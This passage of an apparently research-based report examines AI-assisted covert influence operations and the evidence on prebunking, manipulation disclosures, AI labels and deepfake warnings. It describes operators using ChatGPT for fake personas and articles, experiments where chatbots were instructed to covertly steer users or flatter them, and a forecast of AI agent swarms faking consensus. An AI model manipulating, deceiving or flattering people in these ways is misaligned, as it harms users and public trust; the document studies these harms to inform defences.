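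The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not how much harm it does. The operators behind "Tech and Tariffs" also generated comments to harass Chinese dissidents. A dissident who receives fifty hostile replies in a day suffers about as much whether or not anyone else notices them, but the operation stays in Category 1. Conversely, a false story can reach a national newspaper without convincing many of its readers.

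### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

In October 2026 OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating to Dark Clark, one of two operations in its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators worked from Russia and targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Peru and other Latin American countries. Much of their work aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material.

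Their main asset was the Social Research Center, which supposedly studied relations between India and Latin America. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026), the operators used a fictitious manager, "Mia Clark", to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original research. The evidence indicated that the staff in Latin America did not know they were working for a Russian group. The Burke Institute had copied its articles, whereas Dark Clark's operators paid real researchers for original work.

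The same operators set up a hoax in Peru. They claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools from a fake address in the name of Lima's regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians during the Second World War. The operators reported that some schools complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament.

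That reaction probably explains the Category 5 rating. The press stories exist, but the claim that schools complied comes from people trying to impress a superior, and OpenAI found that they had also taken credit for unrelated events. If the schools did hold the events, one could argue for Category 6, since the operation would have led to concrete action. Neither rating measures how many readers in Poland or Peru thought worse of Ukraine afterwards.

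The other operation, Bogus Bylines, came from Iran. Its operators invented seven freelance writers and offered their articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, to small and medium-sized online outlets. They wrote their prompts in Persian. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reported that they had ChatGPT revise the articles and write the cover letters to editors. Radio Farda's *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران* counted almost 100 articles in 12 outlets. Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026) described one of them, a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" in a small Florida newspaper, which warned Americans about the consequences of the war. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement and which OpenAI rated Category 2.

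The gap between the two ratings fits a pattern OpenAI reported across the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years. Operations that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is a problem for platform notices. Facebook could find the users who had shared the Hoskins column, but only the newspaper could notify people who had read it on its own website.

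### What exposure did to Twitter users in 2016 and 2017

The best evidence on how these operations affect beliefs comes from the campaign that led Twitter to email 1.4 million people in 2018. Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) followed 1,496 Americans who had answered surveys during the 2016 election campaign and shared their Twitter account names, which let the researchers work out which posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency had appeared in each person's feed. They then compared each person's earlier and later answers to see whether people with more exposure had changed their views or voted differently.

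A study of Russian influence accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election found no meaningful relationship between exposure to their posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Exposure was concentrated among a few users and small relative to other political content, which may explain the result. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures, and people who strongly identified as Republicans saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Because exposure was so concentrated, a typical user would have received far fewer than four.

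Bail, Guay, Maloney and colleagues (2020), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, surveyed 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users twice, about a month apart, in late 2017. They used Twitter data to identify who had interacted with accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and found no substantial effect on six measures of those people's political attitudes and behaviour. These users tended to be very interested in politics, to use Twitter often and to have networks of like-minded people, so they may already have been too polarised for the accounts to change them much.

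These results make it unlikely that the tweets caused large shifts in opinion among ordinary Twitter users. Neither study was a randomised experiment, so other differences between people who saw the posts and people who didn't could have hidden an effect. But strong partisans saw the most posts, and I expect that kind of difference to create a false effect more often than it hides a real one.

 

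The studies can't rule out small effects. In 2016 about 78,000 votes separated the candidates across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, a little over half a per cent of the votes cast there. Half a per cent of a sample of 1,496 is seven or eight people, too few to distinguish from chance. The most heavily exposed 1 per cent is about 15 people, so Eady and colleagues could say little about the users a platform would most want to notify. Both teams also studied only Twitter, but the agency had a much larger audience on Facebook, and some of its personas reached people when news stories and politicians repeated what they said.

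Eady and colleagues suggested that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which would make public fear of manipulation itself a harm.

### Does AI change the picture?

Unlike the agency's staff, who wrote their posts by hand, a chatbot can argue with each reader separately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a model that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. Conversations moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model did. The most persuasive configuration shifted opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and a good part of the conversations' effect lasted at least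 a month. Models persuaded best when they packed their replies with factual claims, but those claims were also more often wrong. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found similar effects in real election campaigns. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

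These effects are far larger than anything researchers found for the Russian tweets. But the participants in the experiments had agreed to take part and stayed for a whole conversation. The "Tech and Tariffs" operators instead asked ChatGPT for batches of comments with short character limits, which left no room for the dense factual argument that worked in the experiments. The University of Zurich's operation on r/changemyview came closest to the experiments, with AI accounts writing full arguments to people who had invited them.

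Chen, Kalla, Le and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the difficulty of reaching voters, who, unlike study participants, haven't agreed to take part. They ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people and found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements among people exposed to them. After adding the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But they judged that campaigns could scale up traditional methods much more easily.

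Nimmo had made a similar argument about covert operations in 2024. KQED reported his view that AI lets operators produce more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation Reloaded?*, argued that people already have access to far more misleading content than they consume, so adding to the supply should change little. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepted that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considered it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

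Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, expect the next generation of operations to use swarms of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, and adjust to people's responses with little human supervision. Such agents could join communities, learn how members talk, and test which messages work. The main danger the paper describes is a manufactured consensus, in which a person sees many apparently independent people agreeing and takes their agreement as evidence. This can happen even if no single agent is persuasive or has many followers.

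Their article argues about what AI swarms could do, but they didn't measure a swarm's effect on a real public. The reply that these operations are limited by their reach is also weaker on platforms where anyone can answer anyone. The Zurich accounts reached readers on Reddit without building a following, and the Burke operators replied directly to real Substack users. In August 2026 Meta said it had not yet seen threat actors use AI agents extensively at scale, and that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still kept them from automating everything. Meta also expected its defensive advantage to be temporary. So far, the two operations that OpenAI rated highest got their reach from editors, school staff and salaried researchers, and used AI mostly for paperwork.

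### Which harms could a notice still reduce?

Once a company has removed the accounts, no one is exposed to them any longer, so a notice can only change how people respond to what they have already seen or done. How much that helps depends on the harm.

Warning a user about an operation would probably do little to correct her beliefs, because most people's beliefs seem to have changed little. A follower who did change her mind may also have kept her new opinion for reasons that don't depend on who first suggested it. People who had long exchanges with an AI persona would be an exception, since their experience is closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Platforms could identify these people from their reply histories and warn them first.

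Readers' false sense of what others think is a better target for warnings. When Meta removed the Israeli "Mother-Child" network, its fake replies disappeared too, but a reader could still be left with the impression that most people agreed. The platform can count how many replies under a post came from one operator and tell the reader. This would correct that impression without requiring the company to take a view on the politics. Nobody has tested such a notice, though experiments on fake comments offer some indirect evidence.

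Unwitting helpers have much more to gain from a warning than followers do. If anyone had told the researchers at the Social Research Center who "Mia Clark" was, they could have resigned or asked who was paying them. An activist who had helped to run Facebook's "Resisters" page was in a similar position in 2018. Such helpers are few, often identifiable by name, and able to stop helping at once, whereas a follower has nothing in particular to stop doing. OpenAI said it had shared information on both October cases with the relevant authorities, which may or may not have passed it to the staff.

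Targets of harassment know that somebody is attacking them, but they may not know that fifty angry strangers are one team working for a government. For a dissident with relatives in China, knowing this matters for her safety as well as her morale, and a platform can remove the accounts without her ever learning it. Warning victims of influence operations would be a modest extension of the alerts that Meta already sends to targets of spyware.

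With impersonation, the damage can continue after a takedown because the false material often sits on a website that the platform doesn't control, as it did in the Burke case. A person who knows she has been impersonated can ask the site to remove her name, warn her employer and publish a denial. An impersonated institution can do more. After a single warning, Lima's education authority could have written to every school to say that the instructions about Bandera were forged.

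## Does a warning before exposure build resistance?

A company that knows what an operation is promoting could warn people before they see any of it. Psychologists have studied advance warnings since the 1960s and found that they can work. Simply telling people to be on guard does little. The most reliable warnings rebut the exact argument people later encounter, and their protection fades over days or weeks. But platforms usually learn an operation's arguments only once it is running. Researchers have tested warnings about arguments and rhetorical tricks, but apparently never an advance warning that named a real operation's accounts.

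### How inoculation works

In the early 1960s the American social psychologist William McGuire suggested that people could build resistance to persuasion much as a vaccine builds resistance to a disease. He worked with beliefs that almost nobody questioned, such as the belief that you should brush your teeth after every meal. People gave up these beliefs surprisingly easily when they read an argument against them, since they had never needed to defend them. They held out better if they had already read a weak version of such an argument together with a reply to it.

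Inoculation begins with the threat that someone will try to change a person's mind. She sees that her view is less secure than she thought, which gives her a reason to prepare. She then reads a weakened form of the argument and its refutation. When she meets the argument at full strength, she recognises it and has an answer ready. Prebunking applies the same idea in public campaigns, through short videos, games or messages.

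The refutation can be close to the coming argument or far from it. Suppose an operation is about to claim that Russia had no motive to poison Sergei Skripal, the former Russian intelligence officer who survived an attack in Salisbury in 2018. A "refutational-same" message answers that claim. A "refutational-different" message answers some other claim about the poisoning, in the hope that the practice helps people resist this one. A technique-based message teaches a general trick, such as scapegoating, with harmless examples and no mention of Skripal.

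Across 54 tests in older experiments, inoculation protected people better than no message, and better than a message that only gave reasons for what they already believed. Refuting a different argument from the one people later faced worked about as well as refuting the same one. Inoculation has a modest effect on how people judge online content. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent pooled estimate by Lu and colleagues of 0.20 standard deviations for the ability to tell reliable from unreliable information. With an effect of that size, the average inoculated person does better than about 58 per cent of people who received nothing.

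McGuire's theory concerns people whose existing view comes under attack, so it fits only some influence operations. The operators who posted against American data centres were addressing people who already worried about energy prices, and the followers of a partisan persona mostly agree with her. Warning these people that someone will try to change their minds would be irrelevant. They need to know who is speaking, and they can't learn that from the refutation of an argument.

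### Fake comments under news stories

In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing an advance warning about an influence operation. They studied astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support, by exposing 2,353 people to pro-Russian comments. According to EU vs Disinfo, an EU project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation and whose material the researchers used to write the comments, participants saw invented Facebook previews of news stories from a reliable outlet. The stories covered the Skripal poisoning, the 2016 American election and the use of poison gas in Syria. Two comments under each story cast doubt on Russia's involvement or, in the Syrian case, the Syrian government's. Some participants had first received one of three inoculations.

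The comments changed people's opinions and made people less certain of their views, even among those the researchers had inoculated. Some inoculations helped considerably more than others.

| Inoculation | What people read beforehand | Protection | Nearest platform message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat only | A warning that a persuasion attempt was coming | Very limited | General warning |
| Refutational-different | The warning, and answers to arguments that the comments did not use | Very limited | Rebuttal of the operators' earlier claims |
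| Refutational-same | The warning, and answers to the comments' own arguments | Some at first, none after two weeks | Specific warning that rebuts the campaign's claims |

*Forged Examples as Disinformation* (Zerback and Töpfl, 2021) tested how such comments affect people's perception of public opinion. It used the same three issues and kinds of inoculation, so it adds a new outcome more than independent confirmation. A few comments were enough to bias readers' perception of public opinion. Again, only the refutational-same message helped, and only briefly.

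Refuting an argument helped here, which is a little odd because a wrong argument can still be popular. Perhaps readers who saw the refutation assumed that fewer people would believe the argument. Telling readers that the commenters were invented would address the false impression of popularity more directly, and platforms are well placed to do that. But none of the three inoculations isolates the effect of telling them this.

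The failure of the refutational-different message conflicts with the older experiments. Perhaps McGuire's participants needed only the habit of defending a belief, whereas someone reading about a poisoning needs particular facts. If so, AI makes claim-by-claim defence harder, because an operator can have a model write a new argument as soon as a platform answers the old one.

More hopefully, EU vs Disinfo noted that pro-Kremlin outlets reuse their arguments. In particular, they ask who benefits whenever evidence points to Moscow. They did this after the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine, over events in Syria, and when the Dutch police caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. A platform could rebut that argument before the outlets use it again. It is unknown how closely the version in the warning must match the one users later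 see, and the results for refutational-different messages, which rebut different arguments from those people later encounter, aren't encouraging.

### Prebunking on YouTube and around elections

Most large prebunking campaigns have taught people to recognize manipulation techniques, because a video about a technique can be made without knowing about any particular operation. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five such videos with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). Each video warned viewers about one technique and showed a comic example of it.

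The researchers ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, at about five cents a view, and about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed some of these viewers a single headline and asked which trick, if any, it contained. One headline used a false dichotomy, claiming that caffeine must either keep people up for four hours or do nothing to them. The researchers collected 22,632 answers from viewers and from similar people who hadn't seen a video. Viewers recognised the trick about 5 per cent more often than the others did. The effect size was 0.09, just short of the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest meaningful effect.

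This is still good evidence that a short message can teach something to people who didn't ask for it, and that they remember it for most of a day, since the median viewer answered about 18 hours after the advertisement. But every test headline contained a trick, so a viewer who had only become quicker to suspect tricks would also have scored better. Researchers disagree about how often prebunking improves judgement and how often it only raises suspicion.

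Google and its partners later ran a much larger campaign before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, which reached more than 120 million YouTube users. In YouTube's own surveys, the average improvement was 1.53 per cent. Three months after the vote, Biddlestone and colleagues tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over in 12 countries. Participants watched either a prebunking video or highlights of Lionel Messi's career, then rated social media content. The 50-second video on scapegoating improved their ability to tell manipulative from neutral content by 0.08 standard deviations, and the one on taking things out of context by 0.10. Across all the measures, the significant effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38. Participants rated the content minutes after watching, and the election was over, so the results don't show whether the campaign protected anyone during the election.

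Length seems to matter. The 20-second versions of those two videos had no detectable effect on how well people told manipulative from neutral content, though they did help people name the trick. Most platform notices would take less than 20 seconds to read. But some people don't finish longer lessons. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), an experiment with paid American participants, 15 per cent of those assigned to read about misinformation strategies dropped out, compared with 8 per cent in the other groups. Most of them left on the briefing pages. Users who open an app to see their friends' photographs would presumably leave sooner.

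Few people seem to remember prebunking campaigns. Biddlestone and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen the prebunking video, or another from the same campaign, in the previous three months, and only about 3 per cent of those who answered said yes. This figure understates recall where the campaign ran, because the survey also covered countries where it did not.

A smaller experiment found somewhat better results among people who see Russian propaganda and Western news about equally. *60-Second-Long Counter-Manipulation Inoculation Interventions Somewhere Over the Iron Curtain* tested three one-minute videos on 1,200 people. All three helped people recognize the manipulation technique, and two made them less willing to share manipulative posts. So the method can work on people who already see this kind of material.

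A more basic problem is that influence operations can deceive people about who is speaking without using any of the tricks in the videos. "Ani, 25, Berlin" could share her opinions about Armenia without scapegoating anyone or offering a false dichotomy, so a viewer who had learned all the tricks would have had no reason to doubt her.

### Recognising a trick and acting on it

Experiments on prebunking mostly measure whether people can spot a manipulation technique when asked. A platform would care whether they then believe less of the content or stop sharing it. In the laboratory studies by Roozenbeek and colleagues, the effects were largest on recognition, smaller on judgements of trustworthiness and smallest on sharing decisions. The video on false dichotomies improved recognition by 0.68 standard deviations, judgements of trustworthiness by 0.32 and sharing decisions by 0.22. The scapegoating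 video improved recognition by 0.28 and had no significant effect on trustworthiness judgements or sharing decisions.

Other researchers have found the same gap. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that flag manipulation in chatbot conversations, summarises five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but didn't help them tell true from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. The paper also notes that the evidence comes mainly from static posts, so it is unclear whether prebunking carries over to conversations. This is a serious gap in the evidence for AI influence operations, because their personas can reply to each user.

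Outside a quiz, people also have to remember to apply the lesson. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) put the emotional-language video from the YouTube trial into a simulated feed that participants could scroll, like and share from. In two experiments with real tweets, the video had essentially no effect on what people did with emotional posts. In another, with invented posts that used several manipulation techniques, it didn't reduce the sharing of emotionally manipulative ones. Sharing fell, by 0.16 standard deviations, only when the feed contained nothing but the invented posts about emotional language, which made it closely resemble a quiz.

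Inoculation worked better in another simulated feed. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in Britain on an imitation platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts, and it worked better than tagging them as false. Part of the difference may be that the participants in Britain saw posts that were clearly worth avoiding, whereas emotional tweets aren't necessarily misleading. A feed targeted by an influence operation is probably more like the one Wang and colleagues built from real tweets, with a few fake opinions among many ordinary ones.

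Evidence from live platforms is even thinner. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, noted that there were few field studies of prebunking and none that measured behaviour such as sharing. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) then reported two Twitter campaigns that targeted selected accounts with either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted.

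This null result means very little, because for privacy reasons Twitter showed advertisements to only a random part of any list an advertiser uploaded. The researchers estimated that about 7.5 per cent of the people they had selected may have seen a video, but they couldn't tell which ones. They also showed that measuring over a different number of hours could produce statistically significant effects in opposite directions, all probably noise. A platform running the same trial on its own users would know exactly who had seen the message. Only the companies can make this change, which is the easiest large improvement available in this field.

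### How soon before exposure?

People have to remember an advance warning until they encounter the manipulation it describes. Many experiments leave almost no time between the warning and the exposure. The researchers cautioned that this may have inflated the effects in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, a study in four EU countries. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the effects fade over time in five experiments with 11,759 people. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

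| Inoculation | Straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text refuting a specific claim about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| *Bad News*, a game about misinformation techniques | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant |
| Short video on emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

The inoculation text is the closest of these to a specific warning. It prepared people for a misleading petition suggesting that climate scientists disagree about human-caused warming. Participants who saw only the petition lowered their estimate of scientific agreement by about 5 points out of 100, while those who read the inoculation text before the petition raised theirs by about 7.

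The video's effect seems to last longest, but the figure probably overstates its duration. Participants in that experiment rated social media posts immediately after watching, and the rating exercise helps people remember. In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) found that people who took such a test straight after a video still did better than a control group 48 hours later, by 0.42 standard deviations. Those who took no immediate test did no better than the control group (0.01). Platform users who receive a notice don't take a test, so the second result is the better guide. Maertens and colleagues also describe the video inconsistently, saying in one place that its effect can last a month and in another that it lost significance within two weeks.

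The text results give a rough idea of how long before exposure a warning can come and still work. About half of the effect had gone after eight days. People seem to forget quickly at first and more slowly later, since a constant rate would have left an effect of only 0.07 after 29 days, and the measured effect was 0.28. A constant rate would have left about 85 per cent of the effect after two days and 56 per cent after a week, but the true figure for two days may well be lower.

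To keep at least half of the initial protection, a company would therefore need to warn people no more than about a week before exposure, and preferably no more than a day or two. If the warning is a video about a manipulation technique, with no test to help viewers remember it, even two days may be too long. These estimates come from one message about climate science and one video, and the margins of error are wide.

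Reminders can make the protection last longer. In the text experiment, the effect at day 29 was 0.48 for people who reread the message after about a week and 0.28 for those who read it once, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the video experiment, a reminder that explained the trick again left an effect of 0.44, while one that only repeated the dangers of misinformation left 0.26, barely above the 0.23 for people who got no reminder. Together with the weak result for the threat-only message in Zerback's experiment, this suggests that OpenAI's appeal to the public to "remain alert" for campaigns like the one against data centres would do very little by itself. Weekly reminders would also annoy people over a campaign that runs for months.

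The best-supported kind of warning has to address the operation's actual claims, so a company must find the network and read its posts before it can write one. By then, existing followers have seen much of the material. Maertens and colleagues note that inoculation can still help people who have already met the misinformation, but for them it works more as a correction than as protection. The company also can't know who will come across the operation next, because the records it uses to send direct notices only show people who have already had contact. To protect future readers, Meta would have had to send a warning about the International Burke Institute to a great many people to reach the few who would ever have seen it.

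When an operation resumes after a break, the company has another chance to warn people before exposure because it already knows how the operation works. But Doppelganger had switched to targeting Hungary when it resumed this spring. A warning sent before the break to its earlier targets would have been more than a month old and would have gone largely to the wrong country.

Elections are more promising because they have a known date and attract predictable falsehoods. In 2020 Twitter published messages meant to pre-empt false claims about voting by mail and the election results. Boman (2021) observed that little research in her field, public relations, had tested this approach. A platform could write such messages without investigating an operation or identifying who was behind it, and could show them in the last few days before a vote, which would suit the finding that protection fades.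 They would help only against claims about the voting itself, and the Russian network that posed as local Hungarian media before this spring's election could have avoided making such claims.

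## Does a warning during or after exposure reduce the effect?

Since companies rarely find an operation before it has an audience, most direct notices would reach people during or after exposure. Warnings at that stage can help a lot if they show people exactly how and why someone is manipulating them. They help much less if they only reveal that a message came from an AI or might be biased. The two experiments that show this most clearly tested chatbots, not social media. Researchers have found that a correction shown right after a false headline still helps a week later, but they don't seem to have tested a notice that arrives weeks or months after exposure, as many direct notices would.

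### Two warnings about chatbots

In 2026 two research teams warned people about a chatbot while they were talking to it, and got very different results.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 Americans to get advice from a chatbot. Each participant first rated, from 0 to 100, how true they found eight statements on subjects such as overwork and companies' use of personal data. They then chose a subject on which they had no firm view and sent the chatbot seven to ten messages. The researchers had instructed it to steer every participant towards a harmful belief without revealing this aim. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions.

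For 238 of the participants, a notice appeared in the middle of the screen after the chatbot's third reply. It said that the chatbot could be manipulative, named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social) and tagged any earlier replies that had used a tactic. After a short tutorial, people could choose how much to look at. Every manipulative reply had a small tag. Clicking it highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might be working on the reader and described its hidden aim.

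The 250 people who saw no disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on average, while those who saw them moved 3.3 points, 78 per cent less. The uncertainty range for the difference is about 8 to 16 points, so the effect is large even at the low end. The disclosures started after three replies, when the chatbot had already made part of its case. Because they also labelled those earlier replies, they worked partly as a correction. This makes the result more relevant to direct notices than a result from a warning given at the start would be.

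The disclosures also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, people who received disclosures rated their trust in its good intentions at 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 among people who didn't. They rated how ethical it was at 2.8, compared with 4.6. The gap was smaller for their intention to act on its advice (3.2 against 4.2).

At the end, the researchers told both groups what the chatbot had been doing, then asked how much they trusted AI assistants in general. Trust had fallen in both groups on most questions. The disclosures made a clear difference on only one of the four questions, whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind. The average answer fell from 4.6 to 4.2 among people who had seen the disclosures and barely moved among the others. Because both groups knew about the manipulation by then, the comparison doesn't show how much general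 trust people would have kept if nobody had told them.

Participants who received disclosures challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent of their messages. More often they argued with its advice or asked for other options, and in about 40 per cent of messages they just carried on the conversation. A platform that judged its warnings by how many recipients blocked or denounced a fake account might therefore miss much of the benefit.

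These results depended on information that platforms rarely have. Smith and colleagues had the chatbot choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. When an AI classifier tried to infer the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with the human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. An AI company sometimes has something close to the plan, as OpenAI did with the Burke Institute's promoters, but it has no way to reach the people who read the resulting content.

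*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler warning on 2,610 people. Participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had told to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Earlier experiments had found that such flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict. One group saw no warning, and the others saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation. The mildest version stated only that the chatbot was an AI. A stronger one added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

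The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two stronger banners reduced people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and their inclination to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw them remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because the margin of error on how right people felt extends to about 0.2 standard deviations, but that is well short of the 0.5 in the DISARM experiment.

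### Why did one warning work and the other fail?

| | DISARM | Banner about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| What people learned | The tactic in each reply, the phrase that used it and the hidden aim | That the chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong |
| When they learned it | After the third reply, then with each manipulative reply | From the start, in the same words throughout |
| Explanation | How the tactic might be working on them | None, or one sentence about harm |
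| Type of influence | Pressure towards a belief they were unsure about | Approval of something they had done |
| Effect on influence | 78 per cent less movement | No detectable change |

The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered most. Smith and colleagues tested DISARM's notice, tags, explanations and summary as a package, so nobody knows which part produced the effect.

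Specificity probably mattered. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Someone who reads that a chatbot "may" flatter its users can assume that it happens to be right in her case. That assumption is harder to make when the interface highlights a sentence the chatbot has just written to her and names the trick in it. They also suggest that a warning can give people a false sense that they understand the system, which makes them more willing to rely on it.

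The type of influence may matter as much. People want to believe they behaved well, and none of the banners made them feel less understood or cared for. Participants in the DISARM experiment had chosen subjects they didn't feel strongly about, so it was easier for them to give up the chatbot's view. I suspect this explains much of the gap, but only an experiment that used the same warning on both chatbots could confirm it.

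Influence operations involve both types of influence. The Reddit users whose views an AI account tried to change were in much the same position as the DISARM participants. A partisan who follows a persona because its posts say what he already thinks is closer to the person whose chatbot approves of everything he did. If the comparison holds, a notice would help the Reddit users more than the partisan, who might come to distrust the persona but keep all the confidence it gave him.

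Social media also differs from both experiments because its users don't know they are dealing with a machine. The DISARM participants had knowingly asked a chatbot for advice, so the warning revealed only its hidden aim. A follower of "Ani, 25, Berlin" would learn from a notice that she doesn't exist, which is a larger surprise and may have a larger effect.

### What an AI label changes

Labels that identify content as AI-generated seem to do little to make written arguments less persuasive. They are among the easiest warnings to write, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for some content.

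Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an argument written by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average the arguments raised support for the policy by 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made no significant difference, although about 95 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it. Given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced persuasion by at most about 1.7 points compared with no label. Older people were a partial exception, since the argument moved them about 3 points less when it was labelled as written by an AI than when it was labelled as written by a human.

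The experiment's design made it hard for the label to reduce persuasion. The wording "expert AI model" is almost a recommendation. The researchers had also corrected any factual errors, and a sound argument for importing cheaper medicines doesn't become weaker because a machine wrote it. A label might reduce persuasion more when operators rely on invented personal experience, as the Zurich researchers' accounts did on Reddit.

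Other studies have found that people rate messages lower when they are labelled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI rather than a human. In another, people disliked vaccine messages that they knew an AI had written. But those experiments measured people's opinions of the message or its source, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether the message changed their minds. Readers can think less of a message and still move towards its conclusion, much as the people who saw the banner about flattery trusted the chatbot less but still followed it.

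An AI label also wouldn't tell Ani's followers the main thing they need to know, which is that a covert network invented her. Plenty of honest people use AI to write their posts, and Ani would be just as deceptive if a human had typed her opinions.

### Deepfakes that people know are fake

Even an explicit warning that something is fake may not cancel its influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched what looked like a secretly filmed video of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting he had taken a bribe. Some read beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only a reminder that deepfakes exist. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered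 the confession.

In the second experiment, 32 of the 37 people who saw the fake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of it. So did 25 of the 40 who got the general reminder and 16 of the 34 who got the specific warning. In the control group, 5 of 48 judged him guilty on the basis of the video. The specific warning helped, but nearly half of those who received it still relied on the video.

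Some participants may not have believed the warning, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the first experiment, 52 of the people who received the warning agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of them still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment, about a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat, had a similar result. Half of the 30 people who accepted the warning relied on her confession.

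Clark and Lewandowsky couldn't rule out a more innocent explanation. Carter and his bribe were both fictional, so participants may have treated the video as part of the story they had to judge. The results are also better for warnings than the paper's title suggests. On a scale from −3 to 3, the unwarned group rated Carter's guilt about 2.4 points higher than the control group did, and the group with the specific warning rated it about 0.9 points higher. By that measure, one short warning removed around three-fifths of the video's effect, although the groups were small.

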